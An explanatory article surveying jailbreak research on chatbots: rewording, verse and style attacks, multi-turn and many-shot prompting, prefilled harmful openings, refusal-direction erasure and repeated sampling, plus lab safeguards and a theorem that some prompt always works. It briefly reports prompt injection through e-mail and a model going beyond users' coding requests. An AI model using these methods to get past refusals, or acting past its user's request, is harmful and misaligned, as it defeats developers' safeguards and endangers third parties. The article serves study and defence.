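# Misuse of aligned AI through adversarial prompts, and whether labs can prevent it

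## Misuse, adversarial prompts and the safeguards of AI labs

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to cause harm. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which the companies that build them train to refuse requests for harmful help. Some users word their requests to get that help anyway. Researchers call such a request an adversarial prompt, and if it succeeds, they call it or the method behind it a jailbreak.

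*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a mild early case. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, what tools they would need to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 declined, since cutting down a road sign is vandalism. When they sent the same question with harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply, GPT-4 answered it. Claude v1.3, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also refused the plain question but answered it when they disguised it in a different way.

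Both models have long been superseded, but rewording a request can still get past a refusal. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rephrased harmful requests as questions about the past and raised their success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with 20 rewordings allowed per request. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), all four refused some requests at first, but within 12 hours on each, the investigators had information that could help someone plan a violent attack. The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable", although some relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. OpenAI later reran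 the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but the GAO did not verify this result.

### How an aligned model can serve a malicious user

An aligned model behaves as its developer intends. For a chatbot, that includes helping users and refusing harmful requests, two goals that conflict in the stop-sign question. A malicious user can exploit this conflict with an adversarial prompt, which makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend.

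The same user may not need a jailbreak. Developers often want their models to find security flaws in software when asked, because programmers need to repair those flaws, but an attacker can send the same request word for word. The model then does what its developer intended and still helps the attacker. Anthropic notes that penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, differs from crime in who does it and under what authorisation, and that a model can seldom check either.

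Whether a model counts as aligned also depends on whose interests it is judged against. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A model can then fail by harming society to benefit the user or the developer, so one that perfectly matched a careless developer's intentions could still endanger the public. An answer to the stop-sign question suits the user, but it breaks the developer's rules and endangers drivers at the junction. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) concerns a different conflict, in which an assistant advances its developer's interests to the user's detriment.

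Research on jailbreaks mostly measures a model's behavior against what its developer intended. Wei and colleagues, for instance, define a "restricted behavior" as one the developer trained the model to avoid, and they began with prompts that OpenAI and Anthropic had judged unsafe. This makes experiments easier to score, but it leaves open whether the developer restricted the right behaviors.

### Accidents, planted instructions and models acting on their own

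Misuse differs from an accident in that someone wants the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of models released in July 2026, includes a test for one kind of accident, in which a model overwrites a user's files while carrying out an ordinary task. A model can also take steps that neither its user nor its developer wanted. In coding tasks, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more prone than its predecessor to go beyond what the user had asked, though the rates stayed low.

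The distinction between accident and misuse matters for judging how well alignment works. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued that training had largely stopped chatbots from insulting or shocking unsuspecting users. They pointed out that jailbreaks do not happen by accident. Success at preventing accidental harm may therefore be weak evidence of how well a chatbot resists deliberate misuse.

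Prompt injection differs from misuse by the user in that the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of an assistant with mailbox access that processes a malicious e-mail from a stranger, who then obtains the user's personal data. The vocabulary is not quite settled, since OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when users themselves try to override a developer's instructions, but it tests for jailbreaks and planted instructions separately.

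### The attacker who can only send prompts

Any claim that a safeguard holds or fails depends on assumptions about what the attacker can do, which security researchers call a threat model. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the attacker can type messages into a chat window, read the replies, and use each reply to adjust the next attempt. They cannot see the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. They also cannot edit earlier messages or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

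In *Jailbroken*, an attacker modifies a prompt that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original prompt, and fails if the model refuses. *Jailbroken* classes any other reply as unclear, and does not grade answers for accuracy or usefulness. When researchers define success this way, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests or of attempts on which an attack works) measures how often an attack overcomes refusal, and a wrong or useless answer counts as much as a dangerous one.

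A user in 2026 can do more within the same limits, such as upload images or run a model as an agent that uses software tools over hundreds of steps. Professional testers often get even more access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers see in real time how its automated monitors judged each attempt, which ordinary attackers can't do. Testers with this information should find weaknesses faster than a criminal would.

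When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), the retraining data contained nothing harmful. Someone with a retrained copy needs no adversarial prompt, and the developer has no account to close and no way to screen the replies.

Narayanan and colleagues concluded that aligning models is pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, since they can pay someone to strip the refusals from a downloadable model. This argument is persuasive for scams and disinformation, where an ordinary model is good enough, but weaker for abilities that only the best closed models have. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The publicly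 available Claude Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. An attacker who wanted that ability in June 2026 could not download it, and so had reason to try adversarial prompts.

### How labs train refusals, and what they add

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it and repeats the calculation. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights until these predictions fit an enormous body of writing. A model at this stage can continue almost any text, including offensive text. Narayanan and colleagues recall that an opening such as "Two Muslims walked into a" led GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to produce bigoted stereotypes.

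Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions and then to shape its behavior. Often, people or other AI systems judge which of several replies is better, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more likely. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning in which declining a harmful request counts as the better reply.

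Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, rather than giving it a list of forbidden subjects to look up. Developers have to test the model to find out how far a request can differ from those examples and still be refused. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes many failures to the difference in scale between general training, which covers a vast range of language, and safety training, which uses comparatively little data and can miss forms of attack that the data did not include.

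Refusal training can go too far, because a model that refuses too readily fails its honest users. OpenAI's tests with biology prompts measure both unsafe replies and refusals of harmless questions. Without help from other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, replied safely to 94.3% of prompts in the most severe category, slightly below its predecessor's 95.8%. It wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology questions, down from 8.3% for its predecessor.

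Labs surround the trained model with other layers of protection:

- Classifiers are separate automated systems that judge prompts, replies or the model's internal activity, and they can block a reply.
- Monitoring searches the record of use for patterns that no single message would reveal.
- Account enforcement restricts, suspends or bans users whose behaviour suggests malicious intent.
- Access limits reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted people and organisations, as when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work.

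Labs also commission red-teaming, authorised attempts to break these safeguards, and use the results to repair them.

The word "jailbreak" is ambiguous when a model has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts that get around refusal training, and its standard test for them runs the model without the other safeguards. Anthropic used a stricter definition in June 2026, after a researcher announced that he had broken Fable 5. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only got past the model's conversational refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers against the most serious risks were still working. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that interpretation, but the technical point is sound, because a classifier can block an answer even after a user has persuaded the model to give it.

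### Four standards of prevention

People who disagree about whether labs can prevent misuse are often applying different standards. Four recur:

1. No prompt ever succeeds.
2. No universal jailbreak exists, meaning no single method that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks.
3. Finding a universal jailbreak costs more than likely attackers can pay.
4. The harm that remains is acceptably low.

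Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that no adversarial prompt ever succeeds, which a single successful prompt would refute. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. In a statement earlier in June 2026, the company added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

Labs worry less about narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one or a few specific behaviours, than about universal ones. OpenAI estimates that a serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them helps the attacker little. A universal jailbreak would work on most of them. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. Anthropic reported on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, but it expected that someone eventually would. It is hard to show that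 a model has no universal jailbreak, since a search that finds none may have stopped too early.

Both companies therefore say they aim to make attacks take a great deal of time and effort. OpenAI argues that the effort rises exponentially if every exchange needs its own jailbreak. Whether it does depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges and the attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time, independently at each one. If a single failure ends the attempt, perhaps because the lab closes the account, the chance of finishing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the attacker can try again after each failure, the attack takes about 56 prompts on average (50 ÷ 0.9), which is little deterrent. By this reckoning, bans and monitoring matter as much as how often any one prompt fails.

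Attacks are also easier for some people than for others. A method that took experts weeks to find takes almost no effort to copy once somebody publishes it, and a government can afford attacks that are too expensive for a teenager.

The standard of acceptable harm depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools they have. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots in the GAO's test had offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. A model with many jailbreaks might do little damage if its answers add nothing to what people can find in a library. A jailbreak that almost no one can carry out could still leave an intolerable risk if one capable group needs it only once.

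Deciding what is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and at present the labs largely make it themselves. OpenAI concluded, on the advice of an internal group, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He says the labs listen, but dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to act on it.

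## Experiments on how prompts get past refusal training

Refusal training is the safeguard outside researchers can test most easily. They send a model harmful requests, change the wording and count how many more it answers. Many of the best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but later work has found similar weaknesses in newer ones.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

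Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One reply can usually satisfy all of these goals. An attacker looks for a prompt where no reply can, for instance because any refusal would break an instruction that looks harmless. The model may then answer the harmful request, since the rest of its training favours answering.

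Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training is much narrower than general training, so a model has abilities that the safety examples don't cover. GPT-4, for example, could read requests in a standard computer encoding that looks to a person like random letters and digits. Wei and colleagues think it learned the encoding from its general training data, while its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form.

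"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) tested 30 methods of getting past refusal training on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests and labelling the replies by hand. When the requests were sent unaltered, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. The best combinations of methods raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. Every request succeeded with at least one method on each model. The researchers then tried their three strongest methods on 317 new requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

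The better evidence for the two explanations comes from comparing similar prompts, because a high success rate alone doesn't show why a prompt works. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when instructions discouraged refusal, but none when the researchers reversed those instructions. Encoded requests worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack. The evidence is still indirect, since the researchers could not inspect either company's models or training data.

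Their results also show the limits of training against known attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it refused even a harmless question in that format. Other methods still worked on it. Wei and colleagues suspected that both weaknesses are inherent in how labs currently train models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* builds on their account by hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

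### Poetry and other unusual styles

Safety training that covers only familiar ways of asking might fail against an unfamiliar literary style. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 models from nine companies in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once, with no follow-up. On average, the models gave harmful replies to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful replies to all 20, and GPT-5 nano to none.

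They also had an AI model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, which raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%. This is stronger evidence than the handmade poems, because the researchers could compare each poem with its prose original. The effect differed widely between companies. Verse raised the rate from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful replies to verse than to prose. Since the weakness varies this much, developers can probably do a good deal to reduce it.

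Within the GPT-5 family, the verse requests worked more often on larger models, succeeding 1.5% of the time on GPT-5 nano, 3.7% on GPT-5 mini and 6.1% on GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors, but they have not tested this explanation. It would fit what happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo received encoded text.

Three AI models judged every reply, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of them labelled it harmful. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies as a check, and the researchers report strong agreement. The researchers describe their success rates as a likely lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that AI judges tend to label too many replies harmful.

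*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful requests in five styles other than poetry, including mock theology, bureaucratic prose and stream of consciousness. The prompts also gave the model an analytical task, such as interpreting a text, so they exploited competing objectives as well as gaps in safety training. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, says that poetry fooled 31 AI systems, but that number comes from this benchmark, which the same Italian group ran after its poetry study.

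Across the 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. The theological versions worked best, at 65%, and stream of consciousness worst, at 37%. Models released in 2026 were still vulnerable, with success rates of 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30% for GPT-5.4 and 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded 57% of the time overall, but none worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6.

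The 55% average should be read with some caution. The AI judges were instructed to count a reply as unsafe whenever they were uncertain, and they saw only the reply, so they couldn't check whether it answered the original request. Advice about elections had the highest success rate of any category, at 69%, so the average includes many replies that are much less dangerous than help with a weapon.

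### Long conversations

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) explains this weakness in Wei and colleagues' terms. Safety training has included few long conversations, so refusals may not carry over to them. The model's tendency to keep following instructions from one message to the next also competes with the goal of refusing.

The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, a technology company that sells AI security products. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-message attacks, in which the attacker could adapt each message to the model's previous replies. They scored each attempt as a success or a failure. The table gives results for six of the models. Some of these results come from a report by SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site.

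| Model | Success rate with a single prompt | Success rate in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 against single-prompt attacks, but it is more than twice as vulnerable to attacks made over a conversation. When Conley and Chang switched on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it replies, the success rate of conversational attacks fell by 45 percentage points, to about 43%.

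All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted attacks made over a conversation better than single prompts. The study used different attack techniques in the two settings, so the number of messages may not be the only reason results differed between them. The 6,986 conversation attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model. Attempts within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the conversation figures are less precise than figures from 6,986 separate conversations would be.

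Results were more uniform in an earlier Cisco study of eight models with downloadable weights. According to SiliconANGLE, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, with a success rate as high as 93% against Mistral Large-2. Cisco's summary of the newer results concludes that "no frontier closed model in this cohort" is safe against such persistent attacks. This conclusion is fair if "safe" means that attacks almost never succeed, since even the lowest success rate was about 8%.

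### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is part of what makes these models useful. In 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that attackers can also exploit it. If a long prompt contains many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, the model may continue the pattern. Researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking, where a "shot" is one example.

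Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The quantity that follows the law is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply, which measures how improbable the model makes that reply. If the probability is p, the negative log-likelihood is −ln p, so a value of zero means certainty and a large value means the reply is very unlikely. Writing L for this quantity and n for the number of examples, the law is

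L(n) = C × n^(−α)

where C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that L is 4 when the prompt contains 16 examples. These numbers are invented, but they show how the law works. Each time the attacker uses four times as many examples, L halves:

| Examples in the prompt | L | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2% |
| 64 | 2 | 14% |
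| 256 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each further improvement requires adding more examples than the last. If the law continues to hold, the attack never stops improving as examples are added, and the practical limit is how much text the model accepts. A safeguard that doubled L for every prompt would make the attacker use four times as many examples for the same result. That might defeat the attack on a model that accepts only short prompts, but merely delay it on one that accepts whole books.

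*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) notes that Anil and colleagues also found power laws for harmless in-context learning. The attack therefore seems to depend on the same ability that lets honest users teach a model by example, so it would be hard to remove without weakening that ability. The replication used a small model from 2024, so it does not show how strong the effect is in today's leading models.

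### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to two small models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B. Llama began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began about as many with "I am unable".

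The researchers suspected that safety training had changed little beyond these openings. They tested this by forcing versions of both models without safety training to begin each reply with a refusal. This version of Llama gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests without the forced opening, and to between 2% and 16% with it, depending on the phrase. It had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to help.

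Qi and colleagues compared models with and without refusal training, token by token, as each processed a harmful answer. The models' probabilities for each token differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

A shallow refusal can look safe because the model rarely begins a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one multiplied by the probability that it continues. Suppose safety training cuts the chance of beginning to 0.1% but leaves the chance of continuing at 90%. Ordinary testing will then produce a harmful answer only 0.09% of the time. If an attacker can make the model begin one, the chance rises to 90%.

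In the experiment, the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the trained Llama continue. The attack succeeded 42% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57% with 40. Anyone running a downloaded model can set the start of its reply directly, and some companies have offered paying customers the same control. An attacker who can only send prompts has to get the model to write the start of the answer itself, and many of the prompts that exploit competing objectives do this.

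Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers do not normally begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse mid-sentence. A model that learns instead from ratings of its own replies soon begins nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it produces few harmful beginnings from which it could learn to recover.

The researchers tried to fix this by training the model on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, the success rate with five supplied tokens fell from 42% to 3%. Other attacks also succeeded less often. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an attacker finds by computer search and adds to a request, worked 18% of the time instead of 37% on the same set of requests. The model lost little of its usefulness on harmless tasks. These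 results are good evidence that shallow refusals cause part of the vulnerability, though the remaining 18% success rate suggests that they don't cause all of it.

More recent work suggests that standard training still has this flaw. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a common training method with a new, staged one. In three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text nearly three times as strongly as the common one between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, where the effect of standard training typically fades. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that information about the harm remains inside a model even as it complies. The longer a harmful answer gets, the more clearly the model's internal activity differs from its activity during a harmless one.

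### A refusal direction inside the model

Other researchers have looked for how models represent refusal in that internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a consistent difference between the activations for two groups of prompts appears as a direction in that space.

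In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with downloadable weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. They repeated this at different layers and token positions. Each subtraction gave a candidate direction, and they chose the one with the strongest effect on refusals and the least effect on everything else.

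Two experiments showed that this direction helps cause refusals. When the researchers erased it from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions too. One version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can permanently erase its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes weaken the signal along this direction, so a prompt can have some of the same effect without access to the weights.

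The "single direction" account of refusal now looks too simple. In the original study, Llama-2 7B with the direction erased answered 80% of one set of harmful requests without its usual system prompt, but only 23% with the prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Erasing a direction left several components of refusal in place.

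The basic finding has carried over to some newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method to extract a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra because it requires access to the models' activations.

*Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. These attacks broke the link between detecting harm and declining to help, rather than disguising the request. A classifier that reads the model's activations might still detect the harm.

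### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰), and so a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep asking for free.

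Real attempts differ from this calculation in two ways. First, some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time for half of the requests and never for the other half. The average chance per try is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of the requests, and more tries can never raise this above 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance per try as unknown. "Best-of-N" is the researchers' name for making N attempts and keeping any that works.

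When researchers attempt each request many times, the easy ones succeed early, so the average success rate rises quickly and then slows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fits power laws to these averages for versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, although one small Llama model did not follow the pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the curves are not true power laws and that a different spread of difficulty fits them better. The two approaches could give different forecasts to a lab that can run only 100 attempts per request but wants to predict the success rate after 10,000.

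The other departure is that attempts may not be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) stresses that N attempts count as N only if something varies between them, in the prompt or the system that receives it. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. At normal settings, there is usually enough randomness for repeated attempts to count. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that a model that refuses a request may still give a harmful reply to exactly the same request later.

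Attackers can vary a prompt with small random changes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) finds no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the requests. The models also could not tell successful prompts from failed ones when shown them. Without a recognisable trick to add to the safety examples, developers have little to train against. Tests with one attempt per prompt, such as the poetry study, probably understate what an attacker could achieve by trying many variations.

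### What the success rates leave out

Many of these experiments test a model without the other safeguards a finished product would have. Conley and Chang tested models without content filters or the system prompts that products normally add. Bisconti and colleagues used each company's default settings but did not examine any further filters. The experiments measure how often refusal training fails, but finding out how often a harmful answer would reach the user requires attacking a complete product.

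Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. People are slow and expensive judges, so most researchers use automated ones. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) compares several automated judges with human ratings and finds that existing ones greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work. One reason is that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, which a judge that looks only for refusals will miss. The StrongREJECT judge scores both whether the model was willing to answer and how useful the answer is, and its scores were closer to the human ratings.

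Judges have improved since then but still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies and finds that the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. If one paper reports a 40% success rate and another reports 60%, the difference may therefore come from the judges rather than the attacks.

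Judging errors inflate measured success rates more when researchers allow repeated attempts. For example, a judge might wrongly label 1% of harmless replies as harmful. If researchers count a request as broken when the judge labels any of 100 replies harmful, and the errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* does not establish how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent replies that the judge wrongly labeled harmful.

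## Theoretical arguments that some harmful prompt will always work

Several researchers have tried to prove that every future language model will be vulnerable to some harmful prompt. Experiments can't show this, because they can reveal weaknesses only in models that already exist. The researchers' arguments start from general features of language models, or of computation itself, so they would also apply to models that nobody has built yet, provided that their assumptions hold.

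### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one that writes harmful text and one that writes harmless text. If P(s) is the probability that the model writes a piece of text s when it has no prompt, then

P(s) = αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)

A model learns from many sources, some abusive and others polite. Wolf and colleagues sort these sources into two groups, which correspond to a harmful and a harmless component of the model. P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the harmful and harmless components assign to the same text, s. The number α is the weight of the harmful component before the model reads a prompt, and it is tiny in a well-aligned model.

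A prompt changes the weights because it is evidence about which component is writing. When the text so far is much more typical of the harmful component, the next sentence will probably come from that component too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds of the harmful component after a prompt s:

odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose that each sentence in the prompt is e^β times as likely under the harmful component as under the harmless one, where e is about 2.718 and β measures how strongly a sentence points to the harmful component. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by e^β, and n sentences multiply them by e^(βn). The odds become even when e^(βn) equals (1 − α)/α, which is almost the same as 1/α when α is small. Taking logarithms gives the number of sentences the attacker needs:

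n ≈ ln(1/α)/β

For example, let α be one in a million and let β be 1, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by e.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, harmful to harmless | Weight of the harmful component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1 to 6,700 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 20 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% |

The length of the prompt an attacker needs grows logarithmically as the harmful component becomes rarer. If further training reduced that component from one in a million to one in a billion, the attacker would need only about seven more sentences.

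The theorem itself uses a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It assumes that the harmful component's average score is at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It then proves that some prompt brings the whole model's average score for its next sentence below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. A prompt of this length is enough:

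n = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β

With the example's numbers and an ε of 0.01, this gives about 20 sentences. Wolf and colleagues also prove, under an extra assumption, that most sufficiently long texts generated by the harmful component would work as prompts, so the attacker does not have to find one particular prompt.

The result also applies to models protected by a system prompt and to conversations. A system prompt that tells the model to behave well forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the harmless component, so the attacker must outweigh those as well. Conley and Chang's finding that most models are easier to break over a conversation doesn't necessarily contradict this. Their attackers adapted each message to the last reply, and the theorem gives a length that is sufficient,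 which may be far more than a skilled attacker needs.

A lab could also generate several replies to each prompt and show the user only the best one. If the lab chooses among N replies, the attacker's prompt must be ln(N)/β sentences longer, or about seven sentences for a thousand replies in the example. This is a weak defence because once the prompt makes the model behave like its harmful component, all thousand replies will be bad and the user will still receive one. A classifier can withhold all of them, a case the theorem does not cover.

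The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, because the odds then start at zero and no amount of evidence can raise them. It applies to training that makes harmful behaviour rare without removing it. A prompt also can't elicit knowledge that the model lacks. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, a request for help with a weapon might elicit the harmful component and still get a wrong answer.

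### Whether real models fit the theorem

One objection is that the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. If harmful text is always possible and a prompt can always add evidence for it, then enough evidence will obviously make harmful text likely. The theorem's relevance to real models depends on whether they contain a harmful component that stays harmful after any prompt.

A model can produce harmful text without having an always-harmful component. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and make each sentence harmful with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. No prompt can raise that probability, and the chance that the model writes ten harmful sentences in a row is one in 10²⁰. A mixture in which an always-harmful component had a weight of 1% would write ten in a row at least 1% of the time. Of these two models, the theorem applies only to the mixture.

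A useful model has to respond to its prompts, but it might learn to disregard parts of them or to correct itself after a bad start. If a model had a 99% chance of returning to its harmless component before each new sentence, whatever had come before, no prompt could make the next sentence harmful with a probability much above 1%. Qi and colleagues took a step in this direction by training a model to follow a harmful beginning with a refusal. Their model remained vulnerable to some attacks, but the theorem doesn't show that better training of this sort must fail.

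Wolf and colleagues have a partial answer. They point out that one can always describe a model as a mixture by sorting its training sources into better and worse ones. They also found that the internal representations of Meta's Llama models cluster by whether a text shows good or bad behaviour. Both points make the mixture more plausible, but neither shows that the worse part stays bad after every prompt, which the proof requires. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how closely real models match their description to future work.

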